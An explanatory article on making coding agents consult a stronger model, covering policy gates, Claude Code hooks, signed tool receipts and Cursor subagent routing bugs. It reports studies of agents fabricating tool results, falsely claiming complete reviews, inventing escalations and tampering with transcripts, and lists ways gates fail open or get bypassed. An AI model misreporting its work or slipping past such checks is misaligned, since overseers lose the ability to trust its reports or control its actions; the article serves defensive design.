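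Gates didn't help where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks, whose tools reject forbidden orders themselves, successful attempts fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a faulty gate blocked corrected retries. On another benchmark, which tests whether models call functions correctly, the gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

The experiment has other limits. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks throughout and didn't check whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. Some of the gain may also come from the feedback in the rejection messages about what the agent did wrong. And unlike an illegal cancellation, which is wrong in itself, a payment edit made without a consultation may be correct. The results therefore support using gates to stop forbidden actions, but they don't show that making an agent consult a stronger model improves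 its code.

### Gates that block the wrong calls

A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that were correct. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the blocked change. They included a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that wasn't part of the main experiment:

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
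| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read first | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. Because it is ordinary code, it will make the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up. A gate can also have 100% precision and still miss many violations, because precision doesn't count the ones it lets through.

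Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. It was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate, but the drop was small compared with the 12.4 points that the four gates together added. Removing any of the other gates raised the success rate, even the passenger gate, which had perfect precision. With GPT-5.2, three tasks on which gates blocked calls had worse results than before. A developer should therefore audit each gate separately, and again after changing the executor.

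The read-first gate is the most similar to a consultation gate, because it checks what the agent did earlier, not whether the change is right. It blocked 20 changes that the reference solution makes. A consultation gate will also block correct edits, by design, since it stops every payment edit made without advice. More useful measures for such a gate are how often the agent then consults and finishes the task, and how often the gate blocks an edit that already has valid advice.

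### What blocking costs in longer tasks

GPT-4o mini failed all five attempts at one of the airline tasks because it kept making calls that the gate rejected.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that such recoveries were rare. They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from the original τ-bench, with 2,970 runs in total. The baseline agent acted directly. In two other set-ups, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action before it ran. One of these also included the policy's rules in the checker's prompt. The agent had up to three attempts per turn to get an action past the checker. After that, the harness ran the last proposal anyway.

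Dantas and colleagues appear to describe this experiment in their review. They report that the checks stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but agents rarely completed a task without breaking a rule. In runs where a check blocked at least one action, GPT-OSS-20B still reached the goal 21% of the time on simpler tasks, but almost never on complex retail tasks. Set-ups with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without. In many of the violations, the agent invented a customer's ID instead of identifying the customer properly.

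The checker was a language model, so it could misjudge an action in ways that a fixed rule wouldn't, although the review presents this as blocking in code. The extra tokens include those used in the planning step, so the checks alone added fewer.

The low recovery rate doesn't prove that blocking caused the failures, since agents probably run into more blocks on harder tasks. This effect was large in the airline experiment, where GPT-4o mini, even without gates, scored 13.8% on the tasks where gates later blocked something and 46.7% on the rest. The two studies also measure success differently. Reddy and colleagues looked only at the final state of the database, while Sah and colleagues counted a run as safe only if the agent broke no rule along the way.

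An executor blocked by a consultation gate should recover more easily than one that has to find a new way to rebook a passenger, because the rejection message can identify the one missing call. A developer still has to measure how often the executor makes that call and then returns to the task.

### How hooks block a call in Claude Code

In Claude Code, developers can build gates with hooks, which are commands or other checks that run at fixed points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, as of 22 November 2026, lists 33 such points, called events. The most important ones for a consultation gate are:

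| Event | When it fires | What a hook can do |
|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call runs | Block the call |
| `PostToolUse` | After a tool call succeeds | Record the result, but not undo it |
| `PostToolUseFailure` | After a tool call fails | Record the failure |
| `Stop` | When the main agent finishes responding | Make the agent continue |
| `SubagentStop` | When a subagent finishes | Make the subagent continue |
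| `StopFailure` | When an API error ends the turn | Record the error |

If the executor tries to edit the refund function, a `PreToolUse` hook works like this:

1. Claude Code passes the tool's name and arguments to the developer's script.
2. The script looks for a consultation and doesn't find one.
3. The script writes a reason to its error output and ends with exit code 2.
4. Claude Code cancels the edit and gives the executor the reason.

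Exit code 0 means the script isn't blocking the call, and Claude Code then applies its usual permission checks. If hooks return conflicting decisions, a denial takes precedence. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic said that a denial also holds in the mode that skips permission prompts. The documented exception is a type of plugin called a mod, which can approve a blocked call if the machine has no managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. Users can also turn off their own hooks, but not those an administrator installed through managed settings.

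A `Stop` hook can enforce the other part of the rule, that the agent may not finish without advice. If the hook blocks the agent from finishing, the agent receives the reason and continues. This is weaker than blocking an edit. According to Anthropic on 7 November 2026, Claude Code lets the agent finish after a `Stop` hook has blocked it eight times in a row, unless the developer raises the limit. The hook also doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent or an API error ends the turn.

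The count of blocked attempts to finish resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an executor that keeps consulting an overloaded model never reaches the limit and can continue until its budget runs out. If the executor makes no tool calls, it is allowed to finish after eight blocks. To prevent both, the hook should count failed consultations itself and end the run as "not reviewed" after a set number.

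### What hooks can and can't see

A hook for the editing tools misses edits made through shell commands. To catch these, Anthropic suggests either adding a hook that runs on shell commands and lists the modified files, or scanning the project whenever the agent finishes. Both methods find the change only after it has happened. The `FileChanged` event fires however a file changes, but it can't prevent the change either.

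On Windows, file paths have backslashes, so a script that looks for `/payments/` never finds a match and the edit goes ahead. If Git Bash isn't installed, the agent runs its commands through a separate PowerShell tool, so a hook that covers only the Bash tool never fires.

Hooks in the project's settings also run inside subagents, and their input identifies the subagent. The payment gate therefore covers edits that the executor delegates. But if the stronger model runs as a subagent, the gate covers that model too. This can cause a deadlock if a gate blocks all shell commands until advice arrives. When the stronger model tries to run the tests before giving advice, the gate blocks it, and neither model can proceed. The simplest fix is to give the stronger model only tools for reading.

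When a subagent finishes normally, a `PostToolUse` hook receives its result and the name of the model it started on. But the call that starts a background subagent returns immediately with the status `async_launched`, before the subagent has produced an answer. If the hook counts every successful return as a consultation, the executor can edit the payment code while the stronger model is still reading it.

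The documentation doesn't specify whether hooks fire for the advisor tool, which runs on Anthropic's servers. The safer choice for a gate is the shop's own `ask_stronger_model`, connected to Claude Code through MCP, a common standard for linking tools to models. Claude Code fires the same events for MCP tools as for its built-in ones. The shop then has to build the consultation itself and decide what the stronger model reads.

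### When the hook itself fails

By default, most failures in a hook let the call through. The table shows what happens to a tool call on macOS and Linux if the hook is a command that Claude Code runs before the call:

| What the hook does | Default | With `onFailure` set to `"block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with exit code 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ends with exit code 1 and no valid output | Goes ahead | Blocked |
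| Can't start, for example because of a mistyped path | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Exceeds its time limit (10 minutes by default) | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Ends with exit code 0 but prints invalid JSON | Goes ahead | Blocked |

Exit code 1 is an easy mistake because Unix programs usually use it to report an error. If a hook script finds no consultation and exits with code 1, Claude Code displays a notice but doesn't block the edit. The edit must still pass the normal permission checks, but these don't look for a consultation.

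The `onFailure` setting requires version 2.1.295 or later and works only for commands and web requests. It has no effect on `Stop` hooks, so if the script that should stop an agent crashes, the agent can finish without advice. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by leaving the script out and asking Claude to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should then block.

The gates in the airline experiment failed open too. If a gate crashed, the harness recorded the error and ran the call. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that a programming error wouldn't block valid calls. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but their guarantee holds only while the gates work. In payment code, a developer will usually want a crashed gate to block the call.

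### A gate for the payment code

The shop's gate should refuse every call that could change something until the trace contains a successful consultation with the named model for the current task. In pseudocode:

```
required_model = "claude-opus-5-5"
safe_tools = [Read, Glob, Grep, ask_stronger_model]

before each tool call:
    if call.tool is in safe_tools:
        allow
    else if the trace contains an entry with
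            tool   = ask_stronger_model
            task   = current task
            status = "answered"
            model  = required_model:
        allow
    else:
        deny: "Ask the stronger model about this task first."
```

`Read`, `Glob` and `Grep` are Claude Code's tools for reading and searching files. The gate treats every tool that isn't on the list as one that could change something, so it automatically covers any editing tool added later. The list must include `ask_stronger_model`, because otherwise the gate would block the only call that can satisfy it.

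The gate also blocks shell commands, so the executor can't run the tests or reproduce the double refund before it consults the stronger model, which therefore gets less information. The developer can provide a separate tool that runs only the tests and add it to the list. Allowing certain shell commands by pattern is riskier, because Anthropic calls the pattern filter for hooks "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for firm rules.

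In Claude Code, the gate needs one hook that applies the rule before each tool call and another that adds an entry to the trace after each consultation. The second hook should copy the status and the model's name from the provider's response, never from the executor's text. If the tool reports an overload as ordinary text, Claude Code treats the call as a success, so the hook can't rely on the success event alone. The trace also has to be stored where the executor can't write.

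In this example, the stronger model is overloaded when the executor first asks for advice:

| Step | Call | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the refund function | Allows it | The executor gets the code |
| 2 | Edit the refund function | Denies it, no consultation | The file stays the same |
| 3 | `ask_stronger_model` | Allows it | Error: overloaded |
| 4 | Edit the refund function | Denies it, no answer | The file stays the same |
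| 5 | `ask_stronger_model` | Allows it | Claude Opus 5.5 answers |
| 6 | Edit the refund function | Allows it | The file changes |
| 7 | Edit the job that retries payments | Allows it | The file changes |

A gate that checked only for a call to `ask_stronger_model` would have allowed the edit at step 4, but this one also requires an answer. It would also refuse an edit that the executor sent together with its question, if it checked the edit before the answer reached the trace.

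Step 7 goes through because the answer unlocks every file for the rest of the task. As in the rule for Agent-C, the developer can prevent this by adding the file's path to each entry and requiring a match.

### What to do during an outage

If the stronger model stays overloaded after step 3, the developer has four main options:

| Option | What happens to the edit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | It runs without advice | Every outage turns the rule off |
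| Fail closed | It waits until the model answers | Urgent repairs wait too |
| Retry | It runs after a later attempt succeeds | A long outage outlasts the retries |
| Ask a person | It runs if the person approves | Someone has to be available |

The first step in handling a brief overload is to retry the call. If one call in ten fails and the failures are independent, three attempts in a row will all fail only once in a thousand times. But an overload can outlast three attempts made within a few seconds, so the tool should wait longer after each failure. The tool should also handle the retries itself, because the executor might otherwise stop calling after the first error.

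If the retries fail, asking a person is better than letting the action through automatically. A person can decide that leaving a bug that pays customers twice is more dangerous than applying an unreviewed fix. The trace should record the approval as a person's decision, not as the stronger model's advice, so that later readers can tell them apart.

A `PreToolUse` hook can hand the decision to a person by returning `ask`, which opens a permission prompt. If nobody can respond, as in an unattended run, Claude Code normally denies the call. The hook can also return `defer`, which pauses an unattended run so that another program can collect the decision and resume the run later. However, if the executor makes several calls at once, Claude Code ignores `defer` and applies only the normal permission checks. A developer who uses `defer` should make sure those checks also block payment edits.

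The shop can avoid some of these delays by putting the strictest gate on the release rather than the edit. During an outage, the executor could then prepare a fix on a separate branch, where it can't affect customers, while the release waits for the stronger model or a person. This works only if the executor has no other way to change the live system.

### When the consultation is empty

If the executor sends only the question "Is this fine?" at step 5 and Opus 5.5 replies that it can't tell without seeing the change, the gate still allows the edit at step 6 because the entry's status is "answered".

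The developer can make such a consultation harder to pass off as a review. The tool could automatically attach the proposed edit to each question and require the stronger model to answer "approve", "object" or "can't tell". The gate would then accept only an approval of that exact edit. The gate still couldn't check whether the stronger model had read the edit carefully or received the other files it needed.

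A hook can also consult the stronger model itself, so that the executor no longer has to ask. Claude Code offers three ways to do this before an edit:

- A prompt hook sends the proposed call to a Claude model, which approves or rejects it. The developer should name the stronger model explicitly, because the default is the model that Claude Code uses for background work.
- An agent hook starts a subagent that can also read and search the project, for up to 50 turns. It has 60 seconds by default, and Anthropic describes the feature as experimental.
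- A command hook runs the developer's own script, which can send the edit and the relevant files to any model.

The prompt hook receives little more than the edit, so it could easily miss the job that retries failed payments. An agent hook could find that job, but neither type supports `onFailure`. For payment code, the command hook is probably the best choice, because it can supply the necessary files and block the edit if the stronger model doesn't answer.

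With this design, the stronger model reviews a finished proposal, whereas an advisor can influence the plan before the executor writes anything. If the stronger model rejects the edit, the executor receives the reason and has to write a new version, which triggers another review. The executor may keep proposing rejected edits, much like GPT-4o mini on the airline task it never solved, so the hook should limit the number of reviews and pass the decision to a person once that limit is reached.

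## Agents that report calls they never made, and receipts that expose them

A gate ignores what the executor writes about itself, but people still read its closing message. They can't tell from the sentence "I checked the change with the stronger model" whether the check took place.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, classifies 679 reports (10.3%) as cases of agents misstating their own actions. In one, a user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after claiming to have changed it. People mostly write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the percentage doesn't show how often agents misstate their actions. Controlled experiments give a better idea, although they measure several different things.

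### Tool results without a tool call

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran 13 models on tasks with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. A run counts as fabricated if no tool returned anything but the final answer still reports a result or action that required a tool. Refusals, empty answers and statements of intent don't count. The percentages are shares of all runs for each model, 200 for most models and 50 for three. For another part of the study, Gurram also replaced one argument of the first tool call in these runs with a wrong one, but runs without a call had no argument to replace.

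The rates ranged from 0% to 42.5%. The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 11.0% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |

These figures are probably too low, because the rule that produced them missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged as fabricated. Nobody has yet checked either count against human labels.

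Models that skipped more calls generally fabricated more, but a model that usually makes the call may still invent a result when it doesn't. The language model counted invented results in 28 of the 30 runs in which GPT-4.1 mini made no call, and in 29 of the 120 runs in which GPT-4o mini made none.

Most of the missing calls had a simple cause:

1. The model writes a tool call and, further down in the same output, a final answer containing the result it expects.
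2. The harness looks for a final answer first, finds one, and ends the run.
3. The call never runs, and the user receives the invented result.

Commercial models made no call in 469 runs, and in 462 of these they wrote a call and a final answer together. In the web shop, the executor would write a correct request to `ask_stronger_model`, followed by "The stronger model approved the change." The harness would then discard the request and deliver that sentence as the final answer.

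The rates therefore depend on both the model and the harness. Qwen2.5-14B made a tool call in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Gurram expects that much of the fabrication would disappear if the harness used this format, stopped the model's output after each call, or rejected a final answer that follows a call it hasn't run. None of the 13 models is newer than 2025, so the figures can't predict how often a current executor would fabricate.

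The study also shows that judging an agent by its answer alone can miss skipped tool calls, a lesson that doesn't depend on the age of the models. Three people judged a sample of the answers against short descriptions of the tasks, and they accepted eight in which the agent described a plausible result without calling any tool. A common scoring method that looks for matching words rated Gemini 2.0 Flash correct on 63.4% of tasks. When Gurram checked the calls and their results as well, the figure was 5.6%.

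### What newer agents claim about unfinished work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in working coding agents such as Claude Code. The agents had to review every file in a collection and report how they had done it. One of the five tasks was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release.

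A file counted as read if at least one line unique to that file reached the agent. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. These two shares combined ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The researchers made the tasks laborious on purpose and refined them by testing Claude Opus, so these rates aren't a reliable guide to short tasks or a fair basis for ranking the companies.

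In a further experiment, the researchers told agents in 600 runs to give substantial parts of the review to subagents. This led to more complete reviews, but agents still claimed full coverage in 50.3% of the reviews that stayed incomplete. Smyth and colleagues also quote the safety report on Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An executor that delegates the consultation to a subagent could therefore pass on a false report without inventing anything itself.

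Training against false claims has had limited success. OpenAI trained o3 to admit failure on impossible tasks, but its later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues suspect that graders can't always tell whether the agent did the work, so training rewards answers that look complete. Their experiment doesn't test this.

### Invented consultations

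There appears to be no published measurement of how often agents invent a consultation with a stronger model or a subagent's answer. The evidence comes from measurements of related behaviour and from individual cases.

The closest case comes from a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that had to email its supervisor about a refund request but didn't have the supervisor's address. After asking the customer for the address twice without success, the agent told the customer that it was escalating the case and that a supervisor would be in touch within one business day. It also claimed not to have revealed the customer's internal risk flags, which it had just listed in its message.

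Other agents in the same test claimed to have sent messages or uploaded files when they had not made the calls to do so. One agent clicked a payment button on a travel site and reported a confirmation that did not appear in any tool result. It then entered the flights in the user's calendar as confirmed.

An agent can also base later work on something it made up. In a case from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), an agent failed to download a medical record, invented one, and based its recommendation on it. An executor could likewise make up the advice it expects from the stronger model and then follow it. Its edit would match the made-up advice, so a reviewer who compared only those two texts would find nothing wrong.

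### When the call runs but returns nothing useful

An executor may also make the call and misreport what came back. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (September 2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues forced a model to call a tool and then gave it an unusable result, either an error message or a value that was empty, corrupted, outdated or blacked out. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result didn't support, or declined to answer for a made-up reason, such as a nonexistent policy.

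Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 10.2% of cases with a neutral prompt and in 14.1% when instructed to base its answer on the tool's value. The rate was 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, but that test used a simpler procedure.

The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure. The model was dishonest in none of the cases under the 14.1% prompt when the result was marked as an error, but in 45.3% when the result was marked as a success and the value was blacked out. The web shop's `ask_stronger_model` should therefore return an explicit error if the stronger model's answer is empty, cut off or a refusal. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting failures into explicit errors like this but haven't tested it.

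In tests, a short addition to the prompt cut dishonesty from 14.1% to 0.87%. It required the model to begin its answer with the line `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and listed the kinds of result that count as failed. When instructions only told the model to check the result, dishonesty was still 4.5% to 6.5%, perhaps because the model had no approved way to report a failure. The addition worked less well in the standard prompts of three frameworks, where it cut dishonesty by a factor of about two to five.

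More than 99% of the responses marked FAILED were honest, while almost half of those without the required line contained fabrications. A harness can easily check for the line and treat its absence as a warning. But every tool result in this test was unusable, so the test can't show whether the addition makes models reject good results. An OK would also still be the executor's own report.

The November 2026 study *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford used real files and databases and let agents look for a way around tool failures. Four agents, running on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with planned faults. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a confident answer that was wrong or unsupported.

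Incomplete data caused the most trouble, leading to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access to a file. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table without warning, and the agent reported revenue of $32,000 when the correct total was $48,750. Sethi and colleagues found a fabrication rate of only 3.5% for cut-off results, but those results ended before the requested value, so the model could see that it was missing. Half a sales table looks complete, and advice that stops after its second point may too.

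The three studies count different things, so their rates shouldn't be compared directly:

| Study | What happened to the call | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurram | No tool returned anything | An answer that states a tool's result or action | 0% to 42.5% of runs, by model |
| Sethi and colleagues | It ran but returned nothing usable | An unsupported value or a false excuse | 10% to 25% of responses, by prompt |
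| Kaynar and colleagues | Usually an error or damaged data | A confident answer that is wrong or unsupported | 6% to 26% of runs, by agent |

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor. After the first visible error, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews the agent's steps and can send it corrections. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool result or follow from the retrieved data. If they don't, the agent gets one chance to revise. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

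The increase in correct answers matters because a monitor can also reduce errors by withholding answers indiscriminately. Gurram tested a simpler monitor that cut GPT-4o mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks by withholding a third of the model's answers. Withholding the same number at random would have cut wrong answers to 37.1%.

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor helped least with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It usually didn't intervene in these cases because there was no error, and a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. An early version simply asked the monitoring model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

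### Comparing the report with the trace

Claude Science, Anthropic's product for scientific work, has a built-in reviewer that compares what Claude claims with what ran. According to Anthropic's documentation in August 2026, it works like this:

1. The reviewer rereads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran.
2. It looks for mismatches, such as a result that Claude reports as computed when nothing ran, or an approved step that Claude didn't complete.
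3. It shows the user each finding with the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant place in the transcript.
4. Claude either corrects the work or explains why the finding doesn't apply.

The reviewer runs automatically after responses and from time to time during long tasks. Automatic review is on by default in the more expensive plans, but off in the Pro plan until the user turns it on. The reviewer doesn't repeat any analysis, and Anthropic's description gives no detection rate. Claude can answer a finding without changing anything, so the reviewer informs the user but doesn't force a correction.

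A general reviewer of this kind has to interpret prose, because a scientist's assistant can make almost any claim. The web shop needs to check only one claim, which an ordinary program can do. The simplest solution is for the harness to write the part of the closing message about the consultation. It can search the trace for a successful answer about the current edit and add either "Claude Opus 5.5 approved this edit at 14:02" or "No completed consultation". It should also remove or clearly mark anything the executor writes on the subject, so readers don't mistake it for the harness's statement.

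This comparison fails if the agent can tamper with the trace. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Some agents expected the program that scored them to read their transcripts and tried ways of altering those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. These agents were under unusual conditions, but a developer can't assume that an executor with access to its own log will leave it unaltered.

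### How signed receipts work

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that protects the record with a signature. Its runtime (the part of the harness that runs the tools) creates a receipt for every call. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text.

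The runtime signs the receipt with HMAC, a method that combines its fields with a secret key to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code for an invented or altered receipt without the key. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier but never the key.

Checking a response takes four steps:

1. The model writes its answer and adds a list of its factual claims. For each claim, it states the type of source, such as a tool result or its own inference, and gives the identifier of the receipt that supports it.
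2. A program looks up each identifier. If there is no such receipt, the model has invented the call.
3. The program checks the signature and compares the claim with facts that the runtime extracted from the output, such as the number of emails found.
4. The user sees the answer with a trust level, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 prepared responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. It detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking the model the same question twice and checking for differences detected 45% of the falsehoods and took three to five seconds.

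The results need some caution. Basu, the paper's only author, reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of falsehood, which were equally common, average only 87%. Basu also describes the lookup of invented calls as deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 5.8%. The invented calls planted in the test contained an identifier that didn't exist, which makes them easy to find. A real executor might write "I checked this with the stronger model" and give no identifier. Depending on the model, 8% to 15% of responses lacked the required list of claims. NabaOS treats all claims in such a response as unsupported, which is the right default for a consultation too.

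The printed formula for the signature also leaves out the extracted facts and the number of results, although according to the text, the signature protects that number. Someone could change those fields without invalidating the signature. A developer who copies the design should sign every field a later check relies on.

The paper's title refers to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a checker confirm that a particular model produced a particular output without running the model again. Basu rejects them for interactive agents because they take minutes per query and usually need special hardware. They also don't show whether a reported call took place, since a model can run exactly as intended and still claim to have made a call it never made.

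That is convincing for an assistant that reports on someone's emails. Basu adds that users of such assistants rarely care which model produced the answer, but a developer who pays for a stronger model does. A receipt signed by the shop's harness records only the model name the provider reported.

### A receipt for the refund edit

Suppose that `ask_stronger_model` again attaches the proposed edit and requires a verdict of "approve", "object" or "can't tell". After a consultation about the refund function, the harness could store this receipt:

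```
id:             r-204
tool:           ask_stronger_model
task:           refund-bug
edit_hash:      hash of the proposed edit
question_hash:  hash of the question and attached files
answer_hash:    hash of the full answer
status:         answered
verdict:        approve
model_reported: claude-opus-5-5
answered_at:    14:02:10
signature:      HMAC of all the fields above
```

The harness requires the executor to name a receipt whenever it claims a consultation. A program then checks the signature, the task, the verdict and the edit. The table shows what it would find for different versions of the closing message:

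| The executor's claim | What the program finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Approved, see r-204" | A valid receipt for this edit with the verdict "approve" | The record supports the claim |
| "Approved, see r-205" | No such receipt | The executor invented the call |
| "Approved, see r-203" | A valid receipt with the verdict "object" | The executor misreported the answer |
| "Approved, see r-198" | A valid receipt for a different edit | The approval doesn't cover this edit |
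| "Approved by the stronger model" | No identifier | The claim counts as unsupported |

The harness issues a receipt for every call, including the edit, so the program can confirm that the answer arrived before the edit ran. The shop should also store the full question and answer, because the hashes can only show whether a stored text has changed.

The key needs more protection in a coding agent than in an email assistant. If the executor can run shell commands on the same machine as the harness, it may be able to read the key from a file and sign its own receipts. The signing should happen in a separate process or on another server that the executor can't access. An outside auditor would need the secret key to check HMAC receipts, and could then forge them too. If that is a problem, the shop can use public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can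 create.

If a consultation runs on someone else's server, the harness can sign only what it sent and received, such as the advisor tool's usage entries. For agents whose internal calls the runtime can't observe, Basu checks the results independently, for example by opening every web page the agent cites. Such checks don't work well for advice, because the same model may answer differently when asked again.

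Even a perfect receipt, like a gate, can't show that the advice was good. The question's hash ties the receipt to what the executor sent, so a reviewer can later discover that the question left out the job that retries failed payments, but the signature is valid despite the omission.

The receipt also doesn't show that the executor received or used the advice. The runtime signs it before passing the answer on, so proving delivery requires a record of the next request to the executor. If the stronger model approves the edit but recommends a test for repeated payments, the executor can make the edit, skip the test, and still truthfully cite r-204.

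## Calls that reached the wrong model

A signed receipt can confirm that the executor consulted a model about the refund edit, but it identifies the model only by the name the provider reported. The harness fills in a model name on the executor's request, and the provider's servers then determine which model runs. Either the harness or the servers can send the request to a different model without the executor noticing.

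### Cursor's subagents

Cursor is a code editor whose built-in agent can start subagents and run each on its own model. A developer could use this for escalation by running the executor on a cheap model and defining a subagent that runs on a stronger one. In 2026, users reported on Cursor's forum that subagents were running on the wrong models, and staff confirmed several of these reports.

One confirmed bug affects subagents that an agent pauses and later resumes. In the thread *Subagent `resume` runs an incorrect model*, a user's subagent was supposed to run on composer-2-fast, one of Cursor's own models, but Cursor used the parent agent's model when the parent resumed it. The user's usage log confirmed this by listing gpt-5.4-mini-medium for the resumed calls. The same user had earlier found a bug in which Cursor ran the right model but displayed the wrong name, so the displayed name is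 weak evidence of which model ran.

This bug could do real damage in the web shop. Suppose the stronger model objects to the executor's refund fix, and the executor rewrites the fix and resumes the same subagent to ask about the new version. The subagent would now run on the executor's own model, which could approve the new version without the stronger model reviewing it.

In another case, the parent agent overrode the user's choice of model. According to *Parent agent overrides subagent model settings*, a user had set Cursor's Explore subagent to Composer 2.5, but the parent specified `claude-4.6-opus-high-thinking` in the calls that started background workers. This used up the user's API budget. Staff looked up the request by its ID and found that Cursor's servers had run the model named in the call.

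A check that compares the model requested with the model that answered would therefore have missed the mistake. The program has to compare the model that answered with the one the developer configured. In this case the call went to a more expensive model, but an executor could also write a cheap model's name into a call meant for the stronger model.

A user can also cause the problem by misunderstanding a setting. In *SubAgent Task tool ignores model-specific subagent_type routing*, a user expected subagents with "opus" or "codex" in their names to run on those models, but they all ran on the parent agent's model. Staff explained that `subagent_type` is only a name. The developer has to set the model in the `model` field of the subagent's definition file, where `inherit` selects the parent's model. Misleading names also make the trace harder to read, because a call to `planner-opus` looks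 like a call to Opus.

Even setting the right field didn't always work. *Subagent configured model not honored* describes a case in Cursor 2.4.31, built on 8 February 2026. A user set a subagent to composer-1 and started it from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but Cursor's usage dashboard listed only Opus 4.5. Cursor staff called this a known issue.

Staff replied to reports of the three bugs but didn't announce a fix. For the resume bug, they recommended starting a new subagent with an explicit model each time. For the parent's override, they suggested naming the model in the prompt, which is again only an instruction. Cursor may have fixed any of these bugs since, so a developer should test the current version by starting a subagent, resuming it, and checking the usage log after each step.

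Asking a subagent which model it is doesn't prove which model was called. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open models and compressed versions of them such questions, 500 times each. The answers typically gave only the model's family and developer. When the questions were about technical details such as size, the answers were correct less than 5% of the time. With the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", models from other companies often gave the wrong name. A harness can likewise give a subagent a description that doesn't match the model it runs on.

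### Claude Fable 5 and the switch to Opus 4.8

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that a different model would answer some requests. Automated checks, called classifiers, screened every request and blocked those classified as too risky for such a capable model. Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

In their launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) list three triggers: offensive cybersecurity, biology and the life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning. They warn that the classifiers also block some harmless technical work. In the web shop, a question about how a customer might exploit the double refund could look like offensive cybersecurity.

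Text the executor didn't write can also trigger the block. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* (last revised in or after September 2026), the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A test file that imitates an attack on the payment system could trigger a block even when the question itself is harmless.

Claude's apps and Claude Code switch to Opus automatically unless the user turns this off. The user sees a notice, and the response shows the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If automatic switching is off, a block pauses the conversation instead.

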